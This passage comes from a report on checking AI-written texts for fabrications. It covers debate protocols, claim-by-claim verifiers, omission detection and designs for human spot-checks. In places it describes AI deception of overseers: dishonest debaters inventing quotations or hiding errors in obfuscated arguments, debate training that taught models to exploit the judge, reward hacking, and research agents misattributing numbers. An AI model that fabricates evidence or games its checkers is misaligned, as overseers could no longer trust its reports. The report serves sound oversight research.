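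Software confirmed that each quotation in those debates came from the story. Khan and colleagues note that without this check, a dishonest debater could have invented a different plot. A debate about an AI-written briefing would need a similar safeguard, because a model could support one fabricated citation with another.

Carro and colleagues tested people on scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic airliners, without giving them verified quotations. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent afterwards, which is only a little better than chance. Among judges who had a consultancy instead, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

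AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could have been due to chance. The stronger models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had less to learn from a debate.

Consultancy is an unrealistic comparison, because real models are right much more than half the time. The experiments with a model that was right on three out of four questions are more realistic in this respect, but they had no opponent. None of these results shows how much debate would add to advice from a model that is right 97 percent of the time.

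### Using debate to reward models

Debate could also reduce the number of fabrications rewarded during training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong. The stronger model answered programming problems and logic puzzles, so the researchers could check the judge's labels automatically. Unlike the debaters in the other studies, the critic was free to agree with the answer.

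In three of the five model pairings tested, the critic improved the judge's labels by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. The share it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in those three pairings, while its rejections of right answers hardly changed.

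Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In these tests, a single criticism brought most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Dropping those rounds would take less work and make the method closer to plain criticism than to debate.

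Elasky and colleagues measured label quality but did not train a model on the labels. Carro and colleagues describe two other projects from 2026 that used debate for training. One found less reward hacking than in ordinary training on AI feedback. The other improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

### When the honest side can't find the error

Critics and debaters both need to locate the fault in an argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can prevent this, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater gives a long argument with an error somewhere in it. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't work out which step is at fault.

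A computer can quickly prove that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without finding its factors, which may take far too long to find. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides all the possible factors into 100 ranges, and says of each range that it doesn't contain a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these 100 statements is false, but not which. If only one is false, challenging a statement at random gives the honest debater a 1 percent chance of picking it.

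The judge can't solve this by changing who gets the benefit of the doubt. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can find a fault, the dishonest debater wins. If the judge rejects arguments whenever the other side insists there is an error somewhere, long but entirely correct arguments also lose.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover breaks its argument into smaller statements, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true, without having to say which one is false. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 statements a probability of 99 percent. If one of them is certain to be false, the chance that all 100 are true is zero, so the estimator can still reject the conclusion even though each statement looks probable on its own.

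The prover then has to pick a statement and argue that its probability is too high or too low. If the prover can't tell which statement is false either, it can't find a badly wrong estimate. The prover could try to hide the error again by splitting the chosen statement into more parts. With q parts at each stage, the estimator's probability would then be off by at most 1/q², or one in 10,000 when q is 100.

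The protocol's guarantee assumes that neither side has enough computing power to tell the false statement from the true ones. It also assumes that there is a stable argument for the right answer, meaning one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts shift slightly. An argument that depends entirely on one delicate step is not stable. The guarantee is a mathematical proof about idealised debaters, so it does not establish how many real arguments are stable or how well people would judge such a debate.

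Obfuscation is less of a threat to a list of facts than to a long chain of reasoning. An opponent can look up one claim in a list of 100 without examining the other 99. But when a report's final cost estimate depends on several hundred assumptions, an expert might know that the estimate is far too high and still be unable to say which assumption is responsible.

### Several small fabrications in a long text

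Irving and colleagues discussed debates about long documents, such as a 100-page summary of economic research, but left them for later work. In these debates, the debaters would show the judge small parts of the document while most of it stayed hidden. The experiments with human judges described above did not test this version. Those judges chose between two answers to one question and knew that one was wrong. A reader of a briefing doesn't know whether it contains an error, and the opponent has to find one before a debate can start.

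Debaters may also leave a false detail unchallenged. In a debate about whether acceptance sampling suits a particular factory, both sides might ignore a reference to a book Harold Dodge never wrote, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the book exists.

The rules also affect how many errors the opponent finds. If exposing one fabrication is enough to win, the opponent has no reason to look for the other two. That may be acceptable in training, where a model could lose its reward for the whole text over one fabrication, but a reader who wants to use the briefing needs to find all three. Rewarding the opponent for each confirmed error would encourage it to keep looking.

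The studies of critics come closer to this situation, but each covers only part of it. Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. measured how much critics helped people, but only on short summaries and short programs. Bianchi et al. and Litvak planted several errors in each long document, but they measured what the AI systems flagged. They did not give readers the flags and count how many planted errors remained after the readers corrected the text.

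## Does checking every claim separately solve the problem?

A critic looks for claims that seem wrong, so it can overlook a plausible fabrication. Claim-level verification checks every claim in a text against evidence, whether or not the claim looks suspicious. If the checks were error-free, they would catch all three fabrications in the 100-claim briefing. But the programs that do this drop some claims before checking them and accept some false ones. Even perfect verdicts would not reveal whether a text arranges true claims misleadingly or omits something important.

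### Two sentences, step by step

Suppose the briefing contains this passage: "Harold Dodge argued against fixed sample sizes in his 1954 book *The Economics of the Small Lot*. In 1969 he distinguished acceptance quality control from acceptance sampling."

A program first splits the passage into claims. The sentence about 1969 contains one claim. The sentence about the book, which is claim 47, can stay whole or be split into three: Dodge wrote a book with this title, it came out in 1954, and it argued against fixed sample sizes. The program then rewrites each claim so that a reader could understand it alone, for example by replacing "he" with "Harold Dodge", and searches for evidence. A search for the 1969 remark should find the NIST handbook, while a search for the book should find pages about Dodge but none that mention the title. A language model then compares each claim with its evidence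 and labels it supported or unsupported.

Finally, the program combines the verdicts. FActScore, the 2023 method by Min and colleagues that set the pattern for later ones, reports

supported claims / all claims

If every verdict were correct, the briefing would score 97 percent, but a reader who wants to correct it needs the list of unsupported claims. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) uses a stricter rule that flags the whole answer if any claim fails. Under that rule, a verifier that wrongly rejected just 1 percent of true claims would flag 63 percent of entirely accurate 100-claim texts.

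Later methods changed individual steps. FActScore relied on Wikipedia, while SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches the web for each fact, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that both methods treat every statement as something that evidence could prove or disprove, which doesn't suit texts that also contain advice or opinion. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses it as its main measure of accuracy, with GPT-5 now extracting and judging the claims.

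Searching for evidence on every claim is slow, so some newer systems search less. In *EAVer* (2026), a model rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low and groups the claims by the person or thing they are about. It searches for a group only if at least one claim in it is rated medium or low. If the model rated every claim about Dodge in the briefing as high, it would pass claim 47 without a search. Fabrications tend to be plausible, so this shortcut could skip the claims that most need a search.

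### Claims that change or disappear before the check

Splitting text into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about California and New York banning plastic bags. It splits into one claim per state, but a program could also extract "California exists". Very small claims also lose the context that gives them meaning, which *TriQua* (2026) describes as a main challenge for these methods.

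Lost context can change the verdict. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence says that John Smith supported government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles. If the program shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find that he opposes regulating AI, and the verifier will reject an accurate sentence. The verifier can also wrongly accept a claim. If a sentence calling Miller the architect of an immigration policy becomes "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a different Miller who designs buildings would appear to support it.

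The model that splits the text into claims can also correct an error as it rewrites a claim, so the verifier approves a statement that isn't in the text. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs its model to copy claims word for word. *Retromorphic Testing* has its model keep negations, quantities, dates and expressions of uncertainty, because dropping them may change the claim's meaning.

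Some claims never reach the verifier. Metropolitansky and Larson measured this on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They had a model divide each sentence into pieces of information, then counted how many of the verifiable pieces appeared in the claims each method extracted. VeriScore's claims covered 56.1 percent of those pieces and SAFE's covered 87.4 percent. Claimify, their own method, covered 87.6 percent and was much better than SAFE at leaving out unverifiable material. Claimify discards a sentence if its context doesn't settle what it means, which avoids checking a misreading but leaves the sentence unchecked.

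If these tools omit fabrications as often as other information, all three fabrications in the briefing would reach the verifier 67 percent of the time with Claimify and 18 percent with VeriScore. These figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models may omit fewer claims. Users can at least see the gaps if the program marks the text it didn't check.

### Where verdicts go wrong

Judging whether evidence supports a claim is hard even for people. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims that human annotators had labelled unsupported, all from biographies by the search-based system PerplexityAI. Three of the labels were mistakes, and in one case Wikipedia contradicted itself. Another seven claims required reading a whole page, often to notice that it did not mention something it should have. For example, one biography said that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*,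 but her page did not mention the film and the film's page did not mention her. Rejecting claim 47 takes the same reasoning, since no source is likely to state that Dodge did *not* write the book.

An overall score can be accurate even when some of the individual verdicts are wrong. Min and colleagues reported that their automatic method came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but false acceptances and false rejections cancel out in that score. A verifier that accepted all three of the briefing's fabrications and rejected three true claims would still produce the correct score of 97 percent. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the verifier, most of its mistakes came from accepting unsupported claims.

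The quality of the evidence can matter more than the model's reasoning. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study, led by Matthew DeVerna, of 15 models and more than 6,000 political claims. The models predicted which of six ratings the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given each claim. The researchers scored them by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight. Without outside evidence, the models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models somewhat, but Google's models rarely found useful sources. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries from a curated database, the best score was 0.90, while the same set-up scored 0.27 without them.

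However, the database consisted of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, so the models were often reading a professional's analysis of the claim they had to rate. The result shows that models can use a good answer when they have one, but not how well they would judge raw evidence. For Dodge's imaginary book, there is no published fact-check to read. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of 64 studies of fact-checking with language models, also stresses the importance of validated outside evidence.

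### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A verifier can also wrongly accept a number because it appears in the evidence, even though it refers to something else there. Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked for such mismatches in October 2026 in papers by AI research agents, whose result files show where each number came from. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they could trace 158 to the result the paper described. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and six had no source in the files. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of extra computing work, but the 1.57 in the files was the time a step took in seconds.

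Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared three ways of checking these numbers:

| Check | Traceable claims accepted, of 158 | Untraceable claims accepted, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 |
| AI verifier (Claude Opus 5.5) | about 150 | 19 |
| Strict rule-based checker | 78 | 7 |

Searching for the number alone was almost useless, as expected for misattributed numbers. The AI verifier, which saw the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries from the files, accepted 36 percent of the untraceable claims. All 19 of these mistakes were misattributed numbers, and it accepted none of the six claims that had no source. The error rate may therefore be lower for claims that are invented outright, though six is a small sample.

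The rule-based checker uses no AI model. It finds every entry that rounds to the number in the paper, then compares the words around the number with the words that label the entry. Its score for a match is

shared words / (√(distinct words in both) × √(words in the paper's passage))

The score must reach 0.12. To guard against chance matches, the checker then scores ten slightly different numbers the same way, such as 0.4573 in place of 0.4583, and accepts the original only if it scores higher than all of them. In one paper, the checker accepted an entropy of 0.8749 because the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". In another, the number 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker correctly did not accept it.

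A strict checker leaves many true claims unapproved. It accepted 49 percent of the traceable claims in the sample, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues had deliberately sampled extra claims that the checker approved, so they estimate about 35 percent for the papers as a whole. Of the 126 claims that it did not approve, 80 were traceable, so treating a lack of approval as proof of an error would usually be wrong. But the two methods work well together. Both accepted 52 of the 129 claims that the team had not used for tuning, and 51 of those 52 were traceable.

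Two members of the research team assigned the labels, and all the papers came from one benchmark. The rule-based checker also needs the author's result files. A briefing on the history of sampling inspection has no such files, so its reader would have to rely on an AI verifier or look up sources by hand.

### How a verifier's mistakes add up

Suppose that a verifier accepts 36 percent of false claims and that its mistakes are independent. It catches each of the briefing's fabrications 64 percent of the time, so the chance that it catches all three is

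0.64³ ≈ 0.26

On average, the checker catches 1.9 of the three fabrications and misses 1.1. To catch all three 95 percent of the time, it would have to accept fewer than 2 percent of false claims.

False alarms also accumulate across claims. If the verifier also rejects 10 percent of the 97 true claims, the reader receives about 12 flagged claims, of which about two are fabricated. Looking up those 12 would still find far more fabrications than checking 12 claims at random, which would find 0.36 on average. But if the briefing contained no fabrications, the reader would still get about ten flags.

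Requiring two different methods to accept a claim catches more fabrications but creates more work. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' set of 129 claims, flagging every claim that either the AI verifier or the rule-based checker failed to accept would have flagged 34 of the 35 untraceable claims, but also 43 of the 94 traceable ones. If the same rates applied to the briefing, there would be a 92 percent chance of flagging all three fabrications, but the reader would have about 47 flagged claims to check.

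A verifier's mistakes are probably not independent. It may miss all three fabrications for the same reason, for example because each names a real person and the search returns pages about that person. In the extreme case, it would catch either all three or none. It would then catch all three 64 percent of the time instead of 26 percent, and miss all three 36 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

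### True claims that mislead

Suppose the briefing said, "Dodge distinguished acceptance quality control from acceptance sampling. The US military issued MIL-STD-105D." Both claims are true, but their order suggests that the military was responding to Dodge, though it issued the standard six years before his remark. A program that checks the claims separately will mark both as true.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test called MontageLie from texts of this kind. They split each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events and had a model write them up as if they had happened in the new order. In one example, a man is violent, and his partner then leaves him and goes out with someone else. The shuffled version puts the outing before the violence, so she seems to have provoked him.

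Zheng and colleagues measured how often a method scores an accurate summary higher than a misleading one. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. FActScore, using GPT-4o mini, achieved 50.5 percent, while the same model achieved 64.2 percent when it judged each summary as a whole. Zheng and colleagues then designed a method that checks the facts separately and also compares the order of events with the source. It achieved 65.3 percent, which is clearly better than FActScore but hardly better than judging the whole summary. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably notice more of the changes if it read the whole summary, but a better model would not help a method that doesn't check the order of events.

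Checking each claim separately can also approve a biography that combines details of two people. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) describe an AI-written biography that says Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man from American football. Wikipedia supports each claim in the biography for one Dick Hanley or the other, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100 percent.

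To measure how common this was, Chiang and Lee had models write biographies for names that several people share, using Wikipedia passages that could be about any of them. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. They first accepted a claim if it was true of anyone with that name. They then grouped the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checked each group against a single person's page. With the second method, the average score fell from 94.8 to 78.4 percent for Llama-13b-chat and from 98.3 to 92.1 percent for ChatGPT. Newer models may mix people up less often, and the test was deliberately hard because it used shared names. But a verifier also has to distinguish people with the same name. *EAVer*, for example, groups claims by name, so it could put the claims about both Hanleys into one group and find support for all of them in a single search.

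The word that joins two true facts can also make a sentence false. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence that says Tokyo has about 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. A program could catch this error only if it treated the causal link as a separate claim.

### What the text leaves out

Checking every claim separately doesn't catch omissions, because an omission leaves no claim to check. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she regained her place and became queen. If everything in the biography is accurate, it would still get a perfect score.

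Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI judges notice omissions in clinical notes. They listed the facts in each consultation transcript and corrected a reference note to match. They then made copies of these notes with one error each. Of these copies, 298 left out a fact, and the other 202 added or changed a statement. They tested eight judge designs, which varied in whether the judge had to look for omissions as well as unsupported statements, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

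The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.50. For notes with new or altered content, the eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94. For notes with omissions, they scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Asking the judges to check for completeness mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not the notes were flawed. Two of the designs flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with omissions but also flagged 32 percent of the correct notes.

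Fox and colleagues had more success when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each was in the note. This replaces the open question of whether anything is missing with questions about specific facts. They tested two versions. The first used a series of separate steps and flagged a note if it lacked any fact that the model had graded as critical. The second used a single long prompt, written by an automatic optimiser, that told the model to do the listing and checking itself.

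| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List, then check each fact in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The better of the two still missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. Both did badly when the fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note. Such omissions may do less harm, since the information is still in the note, but a doctor who reads only the relevant section will not see it. The step-by-step version has the advantage of naming the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, so a clinician knows what to look for.

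Giving the judge a list of facts helped, but asking it to check each fact separately helped more. When the team gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts lost much of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. With the same verdicts and the same rate of false alarms, flagging every note that missed a critical fact caught 20.6 percent of the notes with omissions, compared with 7.6 percent for a cut-off on the average.

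The method also needs adjusting to the notes it will check. The single prompt flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. On notes from commercial AI products, this threshold flagged 44.2 percent of those with no confirmed failure, so the team had to set a new one. Human reviewers may not share the judges' weakness at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they found only a quarter to a third of each.

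A transcript shows what a clinical note should contain, but a briefing usually has nothing similar to check it against. VeriScore estimates completeness by comparing the number of supported claims in a text with the number typical for such texts, but a briefing could reach that number and still leave out the most important fact. Checking for specific omissions requires a list of what the briefing ought to cover, which a reader new to the subject would find hard to write.

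## Which verification designs let limited human effort go furthest?

Software that checks every claim still accepts some false ones and flags many true ones, so people have to check part of the text. A spot-check assumes that the checked claims represent the rest, that the checker would recognise a false claim, and that each claim that passes is evidence about the unchecked ones. Several designs make human checking go further by addressing a weakness in at least one of these assumptions. For a list of facts such as the 100-claim briefing, the arithmetic supports letting software confirm the claims it can judge reliably, while people check all the others with the evidence beside each claim.

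### Certify what software can settle

A reader who checks 52 of 100 claims at random has to assume that they represent the other 48, unless software has already certified those 48.

Suppose a program certifies 48 of the briefing's 97 true claims and none of its three fabrications. A reviewer then checks the remaining 52 claims and recognises 80 percent of the false claims they examine. The chance of catching all three fabrications is 0.8³, or 51 percent. If the reviewer instead checked 52 claims chosen at random from the whole briefing, the sample would include all three fabrications only 14 percent of the time, and the chance of catching them all would be 7 percent.

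| Method | Human checks | Chance of catching all three | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 52 random claims | 52 | 7% | 1.75 |
| One reviewer, the 52 uncertified claims | 52 | 51% | 0.6 |
| One reviewer, all 100 claims | 100 | 51% | 0.6 |
| Two independent reviewers, the 52 uncertified claims | 104 | 88% | 0.12 |

Certification saves the single reviewer 48 checks without reducing accuracy. Using those checks for a second reviewer raises the chance of catching all three from 51 to 88 percent. The second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same things. If the second reviewer catches only 40 percent of what the first missed, the chance is 68 percent.

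These figures assume a program that certifies a large share of claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' strict rule-based checker certified only about 23 percent of all the numerical claims they evaluated. If a program performed about as well on the briefing, certifying 35 percent of the true claims and 13 percent of the fabrications, one reviewer would have about 66 claims left to check and a 33 percent chance of catching all three fabrications. A second reviewer would raise that chance only to 58 percent, because neither would look at a wrongly certified claim. The 13 percent is probably too high for a whole paper, since the sample contained extra certified claims.

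How much a program can certify depends on how the author kept records. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their checker on 99 agent-written papers, it certified an average of 76 percent of the numbers from one OpenAI agent and 63 percent from another, but only 8 to 17 percent from each of the other seven agents. They recommend that agents insert numbers directly from their result files instead of retyping them. A certified number can still come from a badly designed experiment.

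The certificate also has to cover the right kind of fault. The Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes US court records, offers a free service that compares legal citations with more than 18 million in its database. The service catches invented cases, but it doesn't catch real cases cited for the wrong point or show whether a later court has overturned a case. Hicks explains that finding overturned cases requires a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated each decision.

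### Put the evidence beside the claim

A reviewer can check more claims, and may judge them better, if each one comes with an exact quotation and its location in the source. Software can confirm that the quotation appears there, so the reviewer only has to decide whether it supports the claim. A system that had to supply a quotation for a fabricated claim would either omit the quotation or invent one that a text search could expose.

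*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of supporting evidence. In the study, 162 people judged AI-extracted answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to the answer, and the rest saw an AI-written explanation of the answer. The percentages in the table are calculated from the study's average accuracy and acceptance rates.

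| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

People checked answers faster with the paragraphs and missed no more errors, but they rejected more right answers. They were faster still with the explanations but missed most of the errors. The researchers had told the AI model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, and it usually did. When the answers were lists or summaries, people judged them more accurately with the full article than with the explanations, and probably than with the paragraphs too.

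Checking the briefing's 52 uncertified claims at 33 seconds each would take about half an hour. Real checks would often take longer, because these participants already knew which article to consult.

Evidence that a model selects to support its own answer can mislead people checking it. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Some students saw the questions with marks on the facts the model had used in its answer. The marks cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds and helped students accept right answers, but students caught only 55 percent of wrong answers with the marks, compared with 72 percent without them. The marks show only the facts the model used, so they don't help readers spot a relevant fact that it left out.

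Showing readers where a model contradicts itself may work better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and suggested that software could find and highlight these. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues compared a model's solution to a math problem with other solutions to the same problem, then rewrote its justification to highlight the disagreements. This made errors easier for AI judges to spot.

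### Highlighting and the text it leaves plain

Software can also highlight doubtful sentences. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 12 people answered quiz questions using AI-written answers about a fictional company. They could open the source documents and had five minutes for each answer. They got 78 percent of the questions right without highlights and 84 percent when suspect sentences were highlighted in one colour. Accuracy was 88 percent when sentences that contradicted the source had a different colour from those whose content was missing from it. Adding written explanations left accuracy at 87 percent, although participants ranked that version most useful.

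These participants could safely ignore the unhighlighted text, because the detector had flagged all 104 false sentences, along with 19 of the 501 true ones. In a later test, the researchers deliberately gave half the answers wrong highlights. Accuracy was 79 percent on those answers and 90 percent on the rest. The two sets had different questions and everyone took this test last, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the harm caused by wrong highlights.

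Detectors usually miss more than that. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector's highlights overlapped with 75 percent of the 10,066 passages that people had marked as false. An AI model attributed 64 percent of the misses to mistakes in the human labels. If the model was right, the detector found about 89 percent of the passages that were actually false. With a detection rate of 75 percent, the chance of highlighting all three of the briefing's fabrications would be 42 percent. With a rate of 89 percent, it would be 71 percent. A reader who checked only the highlighted passages would miss whatever the detector missed. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns designers about this danger, since readers may assume that someone has checked the unhighlighted text.

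The closest evidence on whether readers neglect unhighlighted text comes from translation. In *QE4PE*, Gabriele Sarti and colleagues (2025) had professional translators correct machine translations that contained some planted critical errors. Those who saw highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of the planted errors. Translators working into Italian with highlights changed more than twice as much text as colleagues without them, while those working into Dutch changed about a third less and made their changes mainly in the highlighted passages. The Dutch group's pattern is what we would expect if they neglected the rest of the text, but there were only three translators per language for each type of highlighting, and it isn't clear that the Dutch group missed more errors as a result.

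### Random checks weighted by risk

Random selection makes the checked claims representative, and weighting directs more checks to claims that are likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if wrong. Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) suggested matching effort to each citation's importance.

Checking only the important claims can miss errors in the rest. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, an AI judge assessed each paper's integrity but tested only a few headline numbers. It rated papers by Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as those by an OpenAI agent, but a rule-based checker could certify only 14 percent of the Claude agent's numbers, compared with 63 percent of the OpenAI agent's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the Claude agent reported its headline numbers correctly and was less careful with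 the rest, but they haven't tested this.

A reader can guard against such gaps by keeping some checks random. Suppose the reader has time for 30 checks, and an AI verifier has flagged 12 of the briefing's claims. The verifier flags each fabrication with a probability of 64 percent. The reader checks all 12 flagged claims and draws the other 18 at random from the 88 unflagged ones. Each fabrication then has this chance of a check:

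0.64 + 0.36 × 18/88 ≈ 0.71

With 30 purely random checks, each fabrication would have a 30 percent chance of being checked, and a reader who recognises every false claim would have a 2.5 percent chance of catching all three. Using the verifier's flags raises that reader's chance of catching all three to about 36 percent. If the verifier had missed all three, each would still have a 20 percent chance of being checked, so bad flags would reduce the reader's chance of catching fabrications but not eliminate it.

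The random checks also test the verifier. In this example, the 18 randomly chosen unflagged claims have only about a one-in-five chance of including a fabrication, so finding one there is a reason to trust the flags less. To estimate the total number of false claims, the reader counts each one found as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A false claim among the 12 flagged claims counts once, while one among the random 18 counts about five times because each unflagged claim had a one-in-five chance of selection. Without this correction, the estimate would mostly reflect which claims the reader chose to check.

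### Planted errors and second reviewers

None of these designs helps much if reviewers fail to recognise false claims, and reviewers can't count the errors they miss. An organisation can estimate the share of errors a reviewer catches by planting known errors in the text and removing them afterwards. If a reviewer finds six of ten planted errors and three real ones, they catch about 60 percent of errors, so the text probably had about five real errors and two remain. With only ten planted errors, though, the reviewer's true detection rate could be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent, which puts the number of real errors between 3 and 11.

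The planted errors also have to be about as hard to find as the real ones. A reviewer who catches an obvious error, such as Nixon taking the animals on the ark, may still miss a plausible one, such as Moses taking them. Planting errors makes them more common, so reviewers may be more alert during the test than in their normal work.

Planting errors can reveal weaknesses in checking that reviewers wouldn't notice themselves. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people reviewed a model's responses, some of which contained a planted violation. They named the violation in 38 percent of the faulty responses, and in 30 percent when the model had first asked them clarifying questions. After such questions, they named 23 percent of the violations related to what the model had asked about, compared with 37 percent of the others. Being asked about something may have reassured them that the model had handled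 it. People who suspected a problem but couldn't identify it still agreed with the faulty paragraph 90 percent of the time.

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they both missed without planting any. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks.

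Suppose one reviewer finds six errors in a long report and another, working separately, finds five, with three in common. The second reviewer found three of the first reviewer's six, which suggests a sensitivity of 50 percent. If their five errors are half of the total, the report has about ten:

6 × 5 / 3 = 10

The reviewers found eight different errors between them, so about two remain. With such small numbers, the total could easily be as high as 13.

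The method assumes that the reviewers' findings are independent and that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose the report contains 6 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 80 percent of the time, and 10 hard ones, which each finds 10 percent of the time. On average, each reviewer will find 5.8 errors, with about 3.9 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 8.5, which implies that the reviewers missed only one error, when they actually missed about eight. Plausible fabrications such as claim 47 are likely to be among the hard errors, so it is safer to treat the result as a minimum. The method also doesn't suit the briefing, because it contains only three fabrications. Two reviewers may find none in common, in which case the formula gives no answer.

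### Delete the claims a model is least sure of

Some readers would accept a shorter text if it had fewer errors. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed deleting the claims with the lowest confidence scores and giving a statistical guarantee for the rest. The guarantee is a sound way to reason from checked claims to unchecked ones.

For example, people might check every claim in 99 of a system's texts. A program gives each claim a confidence score, which could be based on how often the system repeats the claim when it answers the same question again. For each text, the program finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim. It then applies the 90th lowest of these 99 cut-offs to all new texts, deleting any claim that scores below it.

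A new text from the same source as the other 99 then has at least a 90 percent chance of containing no false claims after the deletions. Its lowest safe cut-off is unknown, but it is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions in the sorted list, and the program's cut-off is high enough in 90 of them. More generally, with n checked texts and an acceptable failure rate of α, the program uses the cut-off at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

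The guarantee depends on the new text being the same kind as the checked ones. It may fail if the developer updates the model or users start asking about different subjects. It also depends on how well people checked the first 99 texts, because any fabrications they missed could make the cut-off too low.

Even when these assumptions hold, the 90 percent is an average. If half of a system's texts are about famous people and half about obscure ones, the method might succeed for 98 percent of the first group and only 82 percent of the second. *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addressed this by adjusting the cut-off to the features of each question.

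The main drawback is that true claims are removed too. Mohri and Hashimoto achieved guarantees of 80 to 90 percent while keeping most of the original text. How many true claims are lost depends on how well the scores separate them from false ones. If claim 47 scores higher than 40 of the briefing's true claims, removing it also removes those 40. *SpanUQ* notes that scores based on repetition can fail because a model sometimes repeats the same false claim every time. Such a claim gets one of the highest scores in the text.

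Deletion can also remove a premise and leave the conclusion that depends on it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, avoid this by keeping a step only if the steps it depends on remain too.

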